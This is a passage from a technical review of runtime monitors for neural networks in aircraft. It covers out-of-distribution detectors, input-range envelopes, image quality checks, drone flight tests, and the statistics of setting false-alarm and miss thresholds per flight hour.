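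Barkley and colleagues suggest that the choice of detector matters less as networks grow. They compared their Mahalanobis detector with one that examines how sharply the density changes around each feature vector. On the two near-out-of-distribution sets, the Mahalanobis detector had a higher average AUROC with the smallest DINOv3 model (0.71 against 0.61) and a lower one with the middle model (0.80 against 0.83). The two detectors were almost equal with the largest model (0.89 and 0.88).

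Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest caution about that conclusion. They used a much larger DINOv3 model, and their 21 detectors still missed 64% to 94% of the hardest images. Two detectors that converge on one benchmark may not represent the rest.

The 2016 softmax baseline also remains more competitive than one might expect. On the same images, the best of the 21 detectors had a miss rate 5 to 16 percentage points lower than the baseline's, depending on the network. Keeping the baseline but changing the network from ResNet50 to EVA02-L lowered the miss rate by 15 points.

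A detector can also use a vision-language model, which is trained to match images with text. The user gives the model the names of the known classes and a list of things outside those classes. The score is K / (K + N), where K is the image's total similarity to the known names and N is its total similarity to the outside names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested two outside lists on eight such models. One list contained dictionary words far from any known class, and the other contained 20 close relatives of each class, named by a language model.

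The dictionary list missed 1.2% of the plants, compared with 40.4% for the list of relatives. On the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, the dictionary list did worse, missing 74.6% compared with 58.6%. No practical combination of model and detector missed less than 51% of that set. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model missed 6%, so the models could tell the objects apart, but only when given their names.

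### Detectors for networks that locate objects

An object detector such as the runway finder draws boxes around the objects it finds, and an OOD detector usually scores each box. If the object detector draws no box around an unfamiliar object, the OOD detector has nothing to score.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual benchmark for OOD detection in networks that draw boxes around objects. The benchmark runs a network on images that should contain none of its known classes, and counts every box as an error for the OOD detector to catch. Montoya and colleagues found that a network trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one test set. Those images had no effect on AUROC or FPR95, so an OOD detector could score well while the system ignored most of the unfamiliar objects. Some of the test images also contained known classes,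 such as people, so they removed those images.

They then built new test sets at three distances from the training classes. For a network that knew cats and horses, the near set included leopards and zebras. They also measured the share of unfamiliar objects that the whole system both found and marked as unknown, using thresholds that accepted 95% of normal detections. On average, this share was about 14% for the near objects. For the farthest objects, it was about 3% with detectors based on the network's output, or on a mixture of output and features, and about 9% with detectors based on features alone.

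Objects near the training classes were easier to find than far ones, whereas classifiers usually show the reverse. This is probably because a network trained to locate horses will also draw a box around a zebra. But the network was also more likely to mislabel near objects, for example by calling the zebra a horse. AUROC and FPR95 did not differ clearly between the three distances.

An out-of-distribution detector that scores only the objects a model finds could miss an aircraft parked on the runway. The runway finder might draw a good box around the runway and none around the aircraft, which it was never trained to find. A detector that scored the whole image might react to the aircraft, though a distant one would occupy only a few pixels.

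The network's design also limits which OOD detectors can be used. Montoya and colleagues could test only output-based scores on YOLOv8, a popular fast object detector, because it has no separate feature vector for each box. Lowering the network's confidence threshold for drawing a box would give the OOD detector more objects to examine, but would also produce more boxes that contain no object.

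## Checking inputs against the range of the training data

The detectors in the last section compute their scores with a network, but a simpler check needs only a list of limits. Developers record the lowest and highest value of each input parameter in the training data, and the monitor rejects any input with a value outside these limits. The region inside the limits is the training-data envelope.

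An envelope check makes the same comparison as a sensor range check, L ≤ x ≤ U, but its limits come from the data the developers collected, not from the values the quantity can physically take. A correct and ordinary value can therefore fall outside them.

### Limits on one parameter or two

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA are developing a network that estimates it at take-off. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe the network in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. Its inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second over 25 time steps. Each parameter has the same lower and upper limits at every step. If any value falls outside its limits, the software marks the weight estimate as invalid, much as an ADIRU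 flags its own bad data.

These limits can be narrower than the sensors' ranges because the training data are sparse in some region or because the network performs badly there. The network's average error must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and its intermediate sums must stay within set bounds to prevent overflow, but both requirements apply only to inputs within the limits.

If the limits are the lowest and highest training values, the check depends on the two most extreme samples. A single training image taken with the lens cap on would move the lower brightness limit to zero, and the monitor would never reject an image for being too dark. A quantile cut avoids this by ignoring the most extreme values, for example the lowest 0.5% and the highest 0.5%. With those limits, the monitor rejects 1% of inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

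Sometimes the acceptable range of one parameter depends on another. Valot and colleagues allow for rules that reject an input if one parameter is below one threshold while a second is above another. Such a rule would help with the German Aerospace Center's drone, whose person-finding network is limited to heights of 20 to 50 m and speeds of up to 10 m/s. Motion blur in pixels is proportional to speed divided by height, so it is two-thirds greater at 20 m and 10 m/s, which the limits allow, than at 50 m and 15 m/s, which they forbid. A speed limit that rose with height would match the blur more closely, although people also look smaller from higher up.

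An engineer has to think of each of these rules. Fourteen parameters form 91 pairs, and some dangerous combinations may involve three or more.

### Boxes and convex hulls

Separate limits on each parameter form a box containing every combination of the allowed values. The box matches the range of the training data exactly if the data cover all of it. This is possible for some collision-avoidance functions, which advise pilots to climb, descend or turn away from another aircraft. ACAS X, a planned system, takes its advice from tables that need too much memory for current avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them.

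*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranges for a simplified vertical version. The other aircraft is within 3,000 feet above or below, the aircraft's own vertical speed is at most 3,000 feet a minute either way, the closest approach is no more than 40 seconds away, and the previous advice was one of nine kinds. The system has a defined answer for every combination of these values, so developers can generate training data across the full ranges. Four range checks can then determine whether an input is of a kind the network was trained on.

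A fifth parameter, the other aircraft's vertical speed, was zero in every state they used. It added nothing to the distances their method measures between states, so they left it out. A monitor built from the remaining four would accept a state in which the other aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute, although the data contain no such case. An ordinary range check on the fifth parameter would reject it.

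Data from real operations rarely fill the whole box formed by the range of each parameter. If engineers divided each of the 14 helicopter parameters into ten bands, there would be 10¹⁴ combinations, and a million take-offs with one combination each would cover at most one in 100 million of them. Most of the others are probably impossible in flight, but some are merely rare, and a range check accepts those too, even though the training data don't include them.

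A convex hull fits the training data more tightly than the box. It is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. It leaves out empty corners of the box but still includes any gap in the middle of the data and any hollow in the side.

In a test, Christensen and colleagues removed from the vertical collision-avoidance data all states in which the two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. The remaining data still included small vertical separations at earlier times and short times at larger separations, so a box, which limits each variable separately, would have accepted the missing region. The convex hull of the remaining data accepted 54.7% of new points from that region.

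### Operating limits derived from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain before anyone collects data. Christensen and colleagues instead derive one from the data afterwards. Each recorded state xᵢ gets a bell-shaped score αᵢ that equals 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new input x, the method combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

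The monitor accepts x if its score α(x) is at or above a threshold. The score is near 1 for an input close to many recorded states and near 0 for an input in a gap. This method accepted 4.2% of the points in the missing collision-avoidance region. That fell to 0.55% after the researchers supplied examples from the region as states to exclude.

As with the OOD detectors in the last section, the threshold is set from held-out normal data and limits only how often normal inputs are wrongly rejected. If N records are held out and the acceptable rate of wrong rejections is ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. A new record from the same source then has a probability of at most ε of scoring below the threshold. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out records, and a rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999.

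The condition "from the same source" matters. With ε at 10%, Christensen and colleagues tested points from across the true domain, half of them drawn evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges. The vertical monitor accepted only 59% of the points that were truly inside, and the horizontal one 46%, because the recorded states never visit large parts of the domain. The vertical monitor can therefore reject at most 10% of routine inputs but about 40% of valid, unusual ones.

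The number of parameters also affects the error rate. In three artificial two-dimensional domains, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 recorded points, the method wrongly accepted at most 1.6% of points outside the domain. In a five-dimensional domain, it accepted 86%, because a point there has many more neighbours whose small scores add up. Setting the threshold from held-back records largely corrected this.

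The method is also slower than a range check because it compares each input with every stored state. With 600,000 states, checking 10,000 inputs took about three seconds on a powerful desktop computer.

The derived domain covers the states recorded for aircraft, including any unsafe ones that nobody has labelled as unsafe. Christensen and colleagues did not test mislabelled records or a change in conditions between development and service. They present the domain as one piece of evidence that cannot support certification on its own.

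### What the range of an image means

Boxes and hulls both fail on raw images, because a box accepts too many of them and a hull rejects too many. Across thousands of training images, almost every pixel will have been nearly black in one and nearly white in another, so a box around the pixel values accepts practically any image, including random noise.

A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. If the runway finder's 6,410 training images were that size, their convex hull would have at most 6,409 dimensions in a space of 786,432. Ordinary camera noise would push almost any new image outside the hull, even if the runway were clearly visible.

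Developers therefore measure a few properties of each image and set limits on them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls these properties image quality metrics. The report comes from a project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, completed in 2021. Torens and colleagues chose four such properties for their drone's camera after interviewing experts on machine perception.

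| Property | How the computer calculates it | What a low value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey level, divided by 255 | Underexposure |
| Saturation | Average strength of colour, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, divided by 8, where p is the share of pixels at each of 256 grey levels | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels that reach 25 after a filter that responds to abrupt changes | Blur |

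Limits on these properties can be part of the operational design domain, but Dario and colleagues warn that limits on the aircraft and limits on the data do not always match. For example, an aircraft can be in the right position on the approach and still get an image far too dark for its network.

Software can brighten a dark image until its average brightness matches that of the training images, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. Cima and colleagues point out that brightening only moves the problem to another property, perhaps one that nobody is tracking. A brightness check should therefore use the image as it came from the camera.

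### The cost of more checks

If a monitor measures four independent properties and rejects the rarest 1% of values of each, a good image passes all four checks with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. The monitor therefore rejects 3.9% of good images. With 100 independent properties, it rejects 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of good images.

Real properties are usually correlated, which lowers the total rejection rate. If all 100 always went out of range together, the monitor would reject only 1% of images. The designer has to measure the actual rate on images not used in training.

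To keep the total share of good images rejected at 1% with 100 independent properties, each check could reject only about one good image in 10,000. The runway finder's training set has 6,410 images, so on average less than one would lie beyond each limit, and there would be little data for setting it.

A designer could easily reach 100 properties. Glare in one corner may hide an aircraft without changing the image's average brightness much, so Cima and colleagues suggest also calculating the properties for separate parts of the image. Four properties for each part of a five-by-five grid make 100.

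Adding checks also does not rule out combinations of properties that are missing from the training data. If each property could only be high or low, 100 properties would still allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Checking more properties catches more kinds of fault, but it also rejects more good images, and the training data fill a smaller share of the box of accepted values.

Torens and colleagues fitted a curve to the training values of each property and set a cut-off at a quantile, which left the question of how to combine the results for the different properties. They then used the Mahalanobis distance over all the properties together, which needs only one cut-off. They describe choosing it as a trade-off, because a stricter cut-off should leave better detections but makes the network unavailable more often.

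### Twelve drone flights

The German Aerospace Center tested its checks in October 2022 at an airport near Cochstedt. A six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera represented an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site, and mannequins represented the people. Besides the height and speed limits, the checks required the camera to stay within 10° of vertical and the drone to stay inside permitted areas of the airfield.

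The satellite receiver gave height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor subtracted the ground elevation, taken from a stored map, to get height above the ground. A separate monitor calculated the four image properties. The software treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks passed.

All 12 flights followed the same planned route. Six stayed within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, five at 40 m and one at 20 m, all at 5 m/s. The other six broke the limits on purpose. One flew at 80 m, one at 10 m, one at 15 m/s, and one at 15 m/s and a height of 15 m. On the other two, the camera pointed 45° forward or backward. The first flight had no mannequins, and a power problem ended the seventh after two minutes.

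The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers picked 587 at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They measured the overlap between boxes as they had for the runway finder, but required 50% overlap instead of 70% to count a detection as correct. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
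|---|---|---|
| All 587 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the height, speed and angle limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Three simple range checks on flight data produced a large improvement. But most of the flights outside the limits were far outside them, so they show that 80 m is too high for this network and give little evidence about whether the limit should be 50 m, 45 m or 60 m. The researchers had set the limits from the available training data and their own judgement. The combined figures also don't show how much each limit contributed.

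Precision and recall also don't show how many correct detections the limits discarded. If half of the 684 mannequins were in images within the limits, the network found about 298 of those and 51 of the rest, so the checks would have discarded 51 correct detections along with many errors.

Even in images that passed the range checks, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and missing a person is the dangerous error for a landing aircraft. The results come from one week at one airfield, with a deliberately plain background. Images from the same flight are much alike, so the 587 images provide less evidence than 587 independent tests.

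In the demonstration, the operator saw a warning light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds, and could decide to abort. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test what an aircraft would do after a rejection.

Later work at the same centre may help set the limits. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta describe a simulator that can produce rain, snow, fog and different daylight conditions. They want to generate scenes inside the domain and along its edges, monitor them, and use the results to refine the limits.

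### Tape on the lens

For the twelfth flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The height, speed and angle were within limits, so checks on them could not detect the fault. Three of the image properties, brightness, saturation and entropy, also had similar distributions with and without the tape.

The edges property was at most 0.01 in the images with the tape and at least 0.1 in the others, so any threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image without rejecting a sharp one.

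The other three properties, brightness, saturation and entropy, failed because they don't depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into random order would leave all three unchanged. Tape mixes the light from neighbouring points, which mostly changes how the pixels are arranged.

The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tried one fault at one strength and picked out the useful property after comparing the images. One layer of tape might have produced values between 0.01 and 0.1. Fresh snow seen through a clean lens might also have few edges, so a threshold set from these flights could reject good images.

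### Why passing proves little

Cima and colleagues give a general reason why such checks can miss so much. The checks reduce each image to a few properties, a calculation called a projection. If a set of images comes from the intended distribution, their properties must follow the projection of that distribution. So if the properties have the wrong distribution, the images do too. But the properties can have the right distribution even when the images don't, because very different images can have the same properties.

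In the tape test, a monitor that used only brightness, saturation and entropy would have classified the blurred images as normal. Measuring edges as well catches the blur, but a street photograph could still match a runway photograph on all four measures.

The argument is about sets of images, and a single image has no distribution. In flight, a monitor can only check whether each value is within its limits. Suppose the brightness of the training images ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and the camera returns an image with a brightness of exactly 0.9 on each of a hundred approaches in a row. Every image passes, although the hundred together are plainly unlike the training set. Engineers could detect the difference by comparing recorded flights with the training data, but only after the landings.

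A failed comparison is more useful during development than in flight. If the training images are darker than the intended operating conditions, the developers can collect brighter ones before the aircraft flies.

Passing the check is stronger evidence that an input is in distribution when the projection keeps more information about it. Cima and colleagues warn that operating parameters and image quality metrics may be "too shallow", and that people's biases affect which ones they choose. A learned projection, such as the compressed list of numbers inside an autoencoder, can keep more information, and developers can measure how much by checking how well the network rebuilds test images. But developers find it hard to determine which region of the compressed space good images occupy and how they are distributed within it. For altitude or speed, they can usually get the range and distribution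 from the plan for how the aircraft will operate. Whichever projection developers choose, Cima and colleagues ask them to estimate the probability that an out-of-distribution input passes undetected.

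## Turning detector scores into alarms and misses per flight hour

Papers on OOD detection give error rates per image, while certification limits apply per flight hour. Because a camera takes so many images, a detector can look accurate on a benchmark and still raise an alarm every few seconds in flight.

### From images to hours

Suppose a network detects other aircraft throughout a flight, and an OOD detector checks ten of its camera images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At the usual benchmark setting, which rejects 5% of normal images, the detector rejects 1,800 normal images an hour. If the designers can accept one false alarm in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and every image is an independent test, the probability of rejecting a normal image must be at most 10⁻⁴ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is 18 million times lower than 5%.

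A function that works only during landing can have a higher false-alarm probability per image. The runway finder might run for two minutes and process 1,200 images, and the hourly limit then applies to each landing. The detector could reject a good image with a probability of up to 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is still 600,000 times lower than 5%.

Moving the threshold that far would let nearly every unfamiliar image through, so designers would add a persistence filter. Makers of camera surveillance systems also use one. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, a 2026 paper, explains that alarms based on single frames of continuous video would make an otherwise accurate detector unusable, so its detectors must find the same thing in several consecutive frames before raising an alarm.

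If the images are independent, requiring k rejections in a row gives about 36,000 × 0.05ᵏ false alarms an hour. The last column of the table shows what happens if rejected images instead come in minute-long runs.

| Rejections in a row | Time to collect them | False alarms per hour, independent images | False alarms per hour, one-minute runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1,800 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 4.5 | 3 |
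| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.01 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.7 s | 0.00003 | 3 |

If the images are independent, the filter must require at least seven rejections in a row to meet the target. This also delays real alarms when the detector catches only some of the dangerous images. If the detector rejects each dangerous image with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, seven rejections in a row take about 11 images on average. If it rejects only half of them, they take an average of 254 images, or 25 seconds. An aircraft on approach at 140 knots flies 1.8 km in that time.

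### Scenes that last

An unusual but harmless scene, such as low sun on flooded fields, may stay in view for a minute. If the rejected 5% of images all come from such one-minute scenes, they fill three minutes of each hour and cause three false alarms, whether the filter requires one rejection or seven. To ignore these scenes, the filter would have to wait more than a minute, and the aircraft flies more than 4 km in that time.

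According to the surveillance paper, fire detectors react to clouds, steam and grey surfaces, which can also stay in view for a long time. Its system therefore checks the size and colour of the supposed fire as well as its persistence, and temporarily blocks repeated alarms from the same place.

Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of network error. Some errors depend on details so small that changing one pixel might correct them, so an error in one frame does not make an error in the next more likely. Others persist from frame to frame because the aircraft is somewhere with little training data or where the task is harder. A persistence filter removes the isolated errors but not the lasting ones.

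Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that lasting errors are more dangerous than brief ones. In a system with no single point of failure, one wrong output does not cause a hazardous event by itself, but if the outputs stay wrong for longer, another failure is more likely to happen in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. A detector with seven-in-a-row filtering might have 3 × 10⁻⁵ false alarms an hour from isolated rejections, but one harmless unusual scene every 100 hours would add 0.01 an hour. That is 100 times the target, and changing the filter would do little to reduce it.

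### Counting independent tests

Engineers can estimate from recorded flights how many independent tests a stream of images amounts to. They mark each image 1 if the detector rejects it and 0 if not, then measure the correlation ρₖ between images k steps apart. For n images, the effective number of independent ones is about

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Suppose the correlation falls smoothly to 37% after ten seconds. The denominator is then about 200, so an hour of 36,000 images gives as precise an estimate of the average rejection rate as 180 independent images would.

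To predict the number of alarms, engineers need to know how the rejections cluster. In extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, the extremal index θ measures this clustering. It lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly one divided by the average number of rejections in a run. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) describes the index as a way to apply the theory to clustered data. An engineer might count a new run whenever at least five seconds have passed since the last rejection. If 1,800 rejections form three runs, θ is 1/600.

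Clustering also makes the target for a single image easier to meet. If θ stays at 1/600, 600 rejections produce only one alarm, so a detector with no persistence filter can reject one good image in 600,000 and still raise only 10⁻⁴ alarms an hour. But θ may change as the threshold becomes stricter, since a scene that exceeds a loose threshold for a minute may exceed a strict one for only a second. Engineers must therefore estimate θ near the threshold they will use, where they have the least data.

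An experiment with road scenes shows that a few extra frames may add little. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a network that finds road users in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses. The monitor uses the network's internal values to estimate whether the network has missed a road user.

| Monitor's input | Good frames rejected when catching 95% of frames with a missed object |
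|---|---|
| One frame | 82% |
| Four frames, covering 1.5 seconds | 76% |

To catch 99% of those frames, every version had to reject 92 to 95% of the good ones. Even at a 76% rejection rate and only two frames a second, the monitor would reject about 5,500 of the 7,200 frames in an hour of good input. A second version, which also used values from a later part of the network, rejected 83% with one or four frames and 77% with eight.

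These percentages come from 6,019 frames in 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Frames from the same scene are much alike, so the test may be closer to 150 independent trials than 6,019. The scenes total only 50 minutes, so even a monitor with no false alarms would not have shown a false-alarm rate below about 3.6 an hour.

### Misses that come together

Correlation has a larger effect on missed detections, because designers rely on several images to make up for the errors in each one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that warns pilots if they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms it if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows a missed-sign probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

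If the images are independent, the system fails only when the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12. Pai calculates that the network could miss up to 12.4% of images and still meet the objective, but sets the requirement at 10%. At 10%, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Suppose the 12 images form three groups of four, and the network gives the same answer for every image in a group. The system misses the sign if at least two groups fail, which happens 2.8% of the time, or 140 times the limit. If all 12 images are effectively the same, the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. In all three cases, the network meets the requirement of 10% per image.

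Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so the independence assumption is false, but argues that designers can still use it to set requirements if they test the finished system on realistic image sequences. The per-image figure is therefore a useful design target but weak evidence about safety. That evidence has to come from tests of whether the system warns the pilots as the aircraft approaches a sign.

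Pai also estimates that measuring the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, takes at least 26,393 independent images. The formula makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, and Pai calls the result pessimistic. But 12 images of the same sign are not independent, so the number of signs needed could be much closer to 26,393 than to a twelfth of that, about 2,200.

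### How much testing the limits require

If a detector misses each dangerous input with probability p, it catches n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to about 5% when n is 3/p, so if a detector catches that many in a row, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below p.

Suppose an aircraft meets a dangerous unfamiliar input once in 100 hours, and missing one is a hazardous failure with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The detector may then miss at most one in 100,000 of these inputs (10⁻⁷ / 10⁻²). To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need to test about 300,000 dangerous inputs without a miss. If the detector misses one, they need about 474,000 in total.

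The cases must also be independent and as varied as those the aircraft will meet. A one-minute video of glare contains 600 images, so 500 videos would supply 300,000 images but only about 500 cases. Waiting for 300,000 cases to occur in service would take 30 million flight hours, so engineers would have to stage or simulate most of them and then show that the simulated cases are as hard to detect as real ones.

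Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 flight hours takes about 30,000 hours with no alarms, or 47,000 hours with one. Collecting those hours is practical because the detector can run on aircraft in ordinary service without its output being connected to anything. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would collect 30,000 hours in about five weeks. However, five weeks in summer would not include snow, which might cause false alarms. If engineers then adjust the threshold to remove the alarms they found, they need new flight hours to test it.

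The published results are far from one miss in 100,000. Even on the easiest images in the ImageNet comparison, the best detector missed about 1%, and changing the threshold to reduce false alarms would raise that figure.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking the scores of held-out normal data, the same way the operating limits were derived from collision-avoidance records. It needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it does require the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration data and the new input is equally probable.

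*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that standard conformal prediction with n calibration scores cannot control error rates below 1/(n + 1). For lower rates, the threshold becomes infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. Controlling a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per image would take about 360 million calibration images, or 10,000 hours of recording at ten images a second, even if every image were independent.

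The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. If they use 99 scores to set a false alarm rate of 1%, about one set in seven gives an actual rate above 2%, and one in 20 gives a rate above 3%. An aircraft maker uses one calibration set for the whole fleet, so it can't rely on the average. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 scores, with the threshold above all of them.

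The false alarm rate is also an average over operating conditions. If a tenth of flights take place at dusk, a detector that rejects half the dusk images and none of the others has a 5% false alarm rate. Pasche and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to guarantee the rate for each condition separately without further assumptions.

Controlling the false alarm rate does not make a detector useful. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. A detector that scored every image at random would still have exactly the intended false alarm rate, but if that rate were 5%, it would miss 95% of the dangerous images.

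Successive images in flight are not exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a forecast that starts just after a rare heat spike. The next day is also likely to be hot, so the forecaster can't treat it as interchangeable with a mild day in the calibration data. Shuffling the recorded images doesn't solve the problem. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on detecting network attacks, warns that reordering a dataset can leave its data points dependent while hiding that dependence from a diagnostic test.

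Some robotics researchers deal with correlation by treating each robot run as one test. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores from each successful run and sets the threshold from the highest smoothed score in each. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold during the run, because scores naturally change as a robot carries out a task. Both methods limit the probability of any false alarm during a run, if the runs are exchangeable.

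If each landing counted as one run for the runway finder, correlation between images of the same landing would not matter, but a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per landing would need at least 9,999 recorded landings. Landings at the same airport on the same foggy morning are not independent either. The robot paper that uses the highest scores also warns that changing conditions, hardware wear and sensor drift can invalidate the guarantee.

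### Fitting the tail of the scores

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate rates lower than the calibration data can show directly. Engineers choose a high score u that only a few normal images exceed, and fit a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. For any higher score y, the formula is

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025), which applies the theory to image classifiers, distinguishes exponential (ξ = 0), heavy (ξ > 0) and bounded (ξ < 0) tails.

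Suppose engineers score 10,000 independent normal images, and 100 of them exceed u. They estimate that σ is 1 and ξ is 0, so the probability that a normal image exceeds the threshold falls by a factor of e for each unit they raise it above u. To reach a false-alarm probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per image, they place the threshold 15.1 units above u. But with 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If ξ is really 0.1, the false-alarm probability at that threshold is about 10⁻⁶ per image, or one false alarm every 28 hours instead of every 10,000. To meet the target, the threshold would have to be 35 units above u, and the detector might then reject almost nothing.

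Pasche and colleagues confirm that such fits can set the threshold too low when calibration data are limited. They suggest setting the threshold at the upper end of its confidence interval instead of at the best estimate. Their proof divides the permitted error between the threshold and the interval. For a target of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, an even split would require an interval that is wrong only about once in 700 million calibrations. They tested the method in simulations and on flood forecasts.

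*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, a 2026 position paper, calls a threshold from such a fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". It recommends that engineers check the threshold on held-out data, allowing for dependence, uncertainty in the fitted values, and changes between calibration and service.

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) applies the same theory to misses. If an OOD detector's developers have 100 examples of dangerous images, a threshold just low enough to reject all of them would still miss about one new dangerous image in 100. Gruffaz and colleagues lower the threshold further by a safety margin, estimated from the spread of the most normal-looking examples. With 100 examples, the margin is about three times the average excess of the ten most normal-looking.

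On synthetic data, their method kept the miss rate to about 1/(N ln N) for N examples, or 0.2% for 100. If that held for dangerous images, about 11,000 examples would be enough to set a threshold for a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, but verifying that rate would still take 300,000.

Gruffaz and colleagues call their analysis an optimistic scenario because some common distributions, such as the log-normal, do not satisfy its assumptions. The assumptions are also difficult, and sometimes impossible, to check. The method is sensitive to mislabelled examples and may not work well when the scores form several clusters. Scores for dangerous inputs to a runway finder probably would form several clusters, since fog, glare and a parked aircraft have little in common. The real data in their main tests came from fraud, corruption and cancer screening, and no set had more than 492 positive cases. Even a classifier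 that caught all 492 would only have shown a miss rate below about 0.6%.

### Tests that run throughout a flight

Sequential tests combine the evidence from successive images. One kind uses a martingale, which works like a fair bet. The test starts with a stake of 1 and, for each image, multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p), where p is the share of calibration images that look at least as unusual. An image with p = 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and an ordinary image with p = 0.8 multiplies it by 0.56.

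If the images are normal and independent, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If designers set the alarm at 10,000, the probability of a false alarm during a flight is at most 10⁻⁴, however long the flight lasts. Six images in a row with p = 0.01 would trigger the alarm.

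The stake tends to shrink during normal flight, so after an hour the test would react very slowly. An e-detector avoids this by starting a new bet at every image. If the assumptions hold, the average number of images between false alarms is at least the alarm threshold. At 10 images per second, a threshold of 360 million is enough for an average of at most one false alarm in 10,000 hours, and 13 images with p = 0.01 would reach it in 1.3 seconds.

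But a harmless scene that lasts a minute could produce the same 13 images. After the first unusual image, the next is very likely to be unusual too, so the average multiplier is no longer 1 and the guarantee fails.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested e-detectors on models that keep adapting after deployment. On synthetic independent data, the detectors stayed within the expected number of alarms at every threshold and stream length. On real data, the p-values were not valid, so the e-detectors' guarantees no longer held. The paper also tried a classical detector that allowed for dependence over time. It raised an alarm in all 36 runs on each of four data streams and in none of the 36 on the fifth. The median time to alarm was 5,076 steps, which would be eight and a half minutes at ten images a second. Either the dependence in those four streams lasted longer than the detector allowed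 for, or the streams really changed.

A sequential test can also make false alarms less likely at certain times. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) checks a learned function meant to show that a robot will stay out of unsafe states. If that function is valid, the probability of an alarm in a run of up to 400 steps is at most α. With the default settings, the probability of an alarm by the halfway point is at most about 14% of α, so most of the permitted false-alarm probability falls in the second half. A landing aid might need the opposite, because a false alarm is more disruptive close to the ground.

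Methods that examine sequences can also take too long to run. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, another 2026 paper, compares detectors for software agents that learn by trial and error. One of them, DEXTER, took between 4 and 117 milliseconds to extract its features at each step, while a detector that checks ten images a second has only 100 milliseconds for each image. The paper's own detector took 1.7 microseconds. The paper also reports detection delay and the alarm rate on clean data, which engineers need to calculate rates per flight hour.

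### How often dangerous inputs occur

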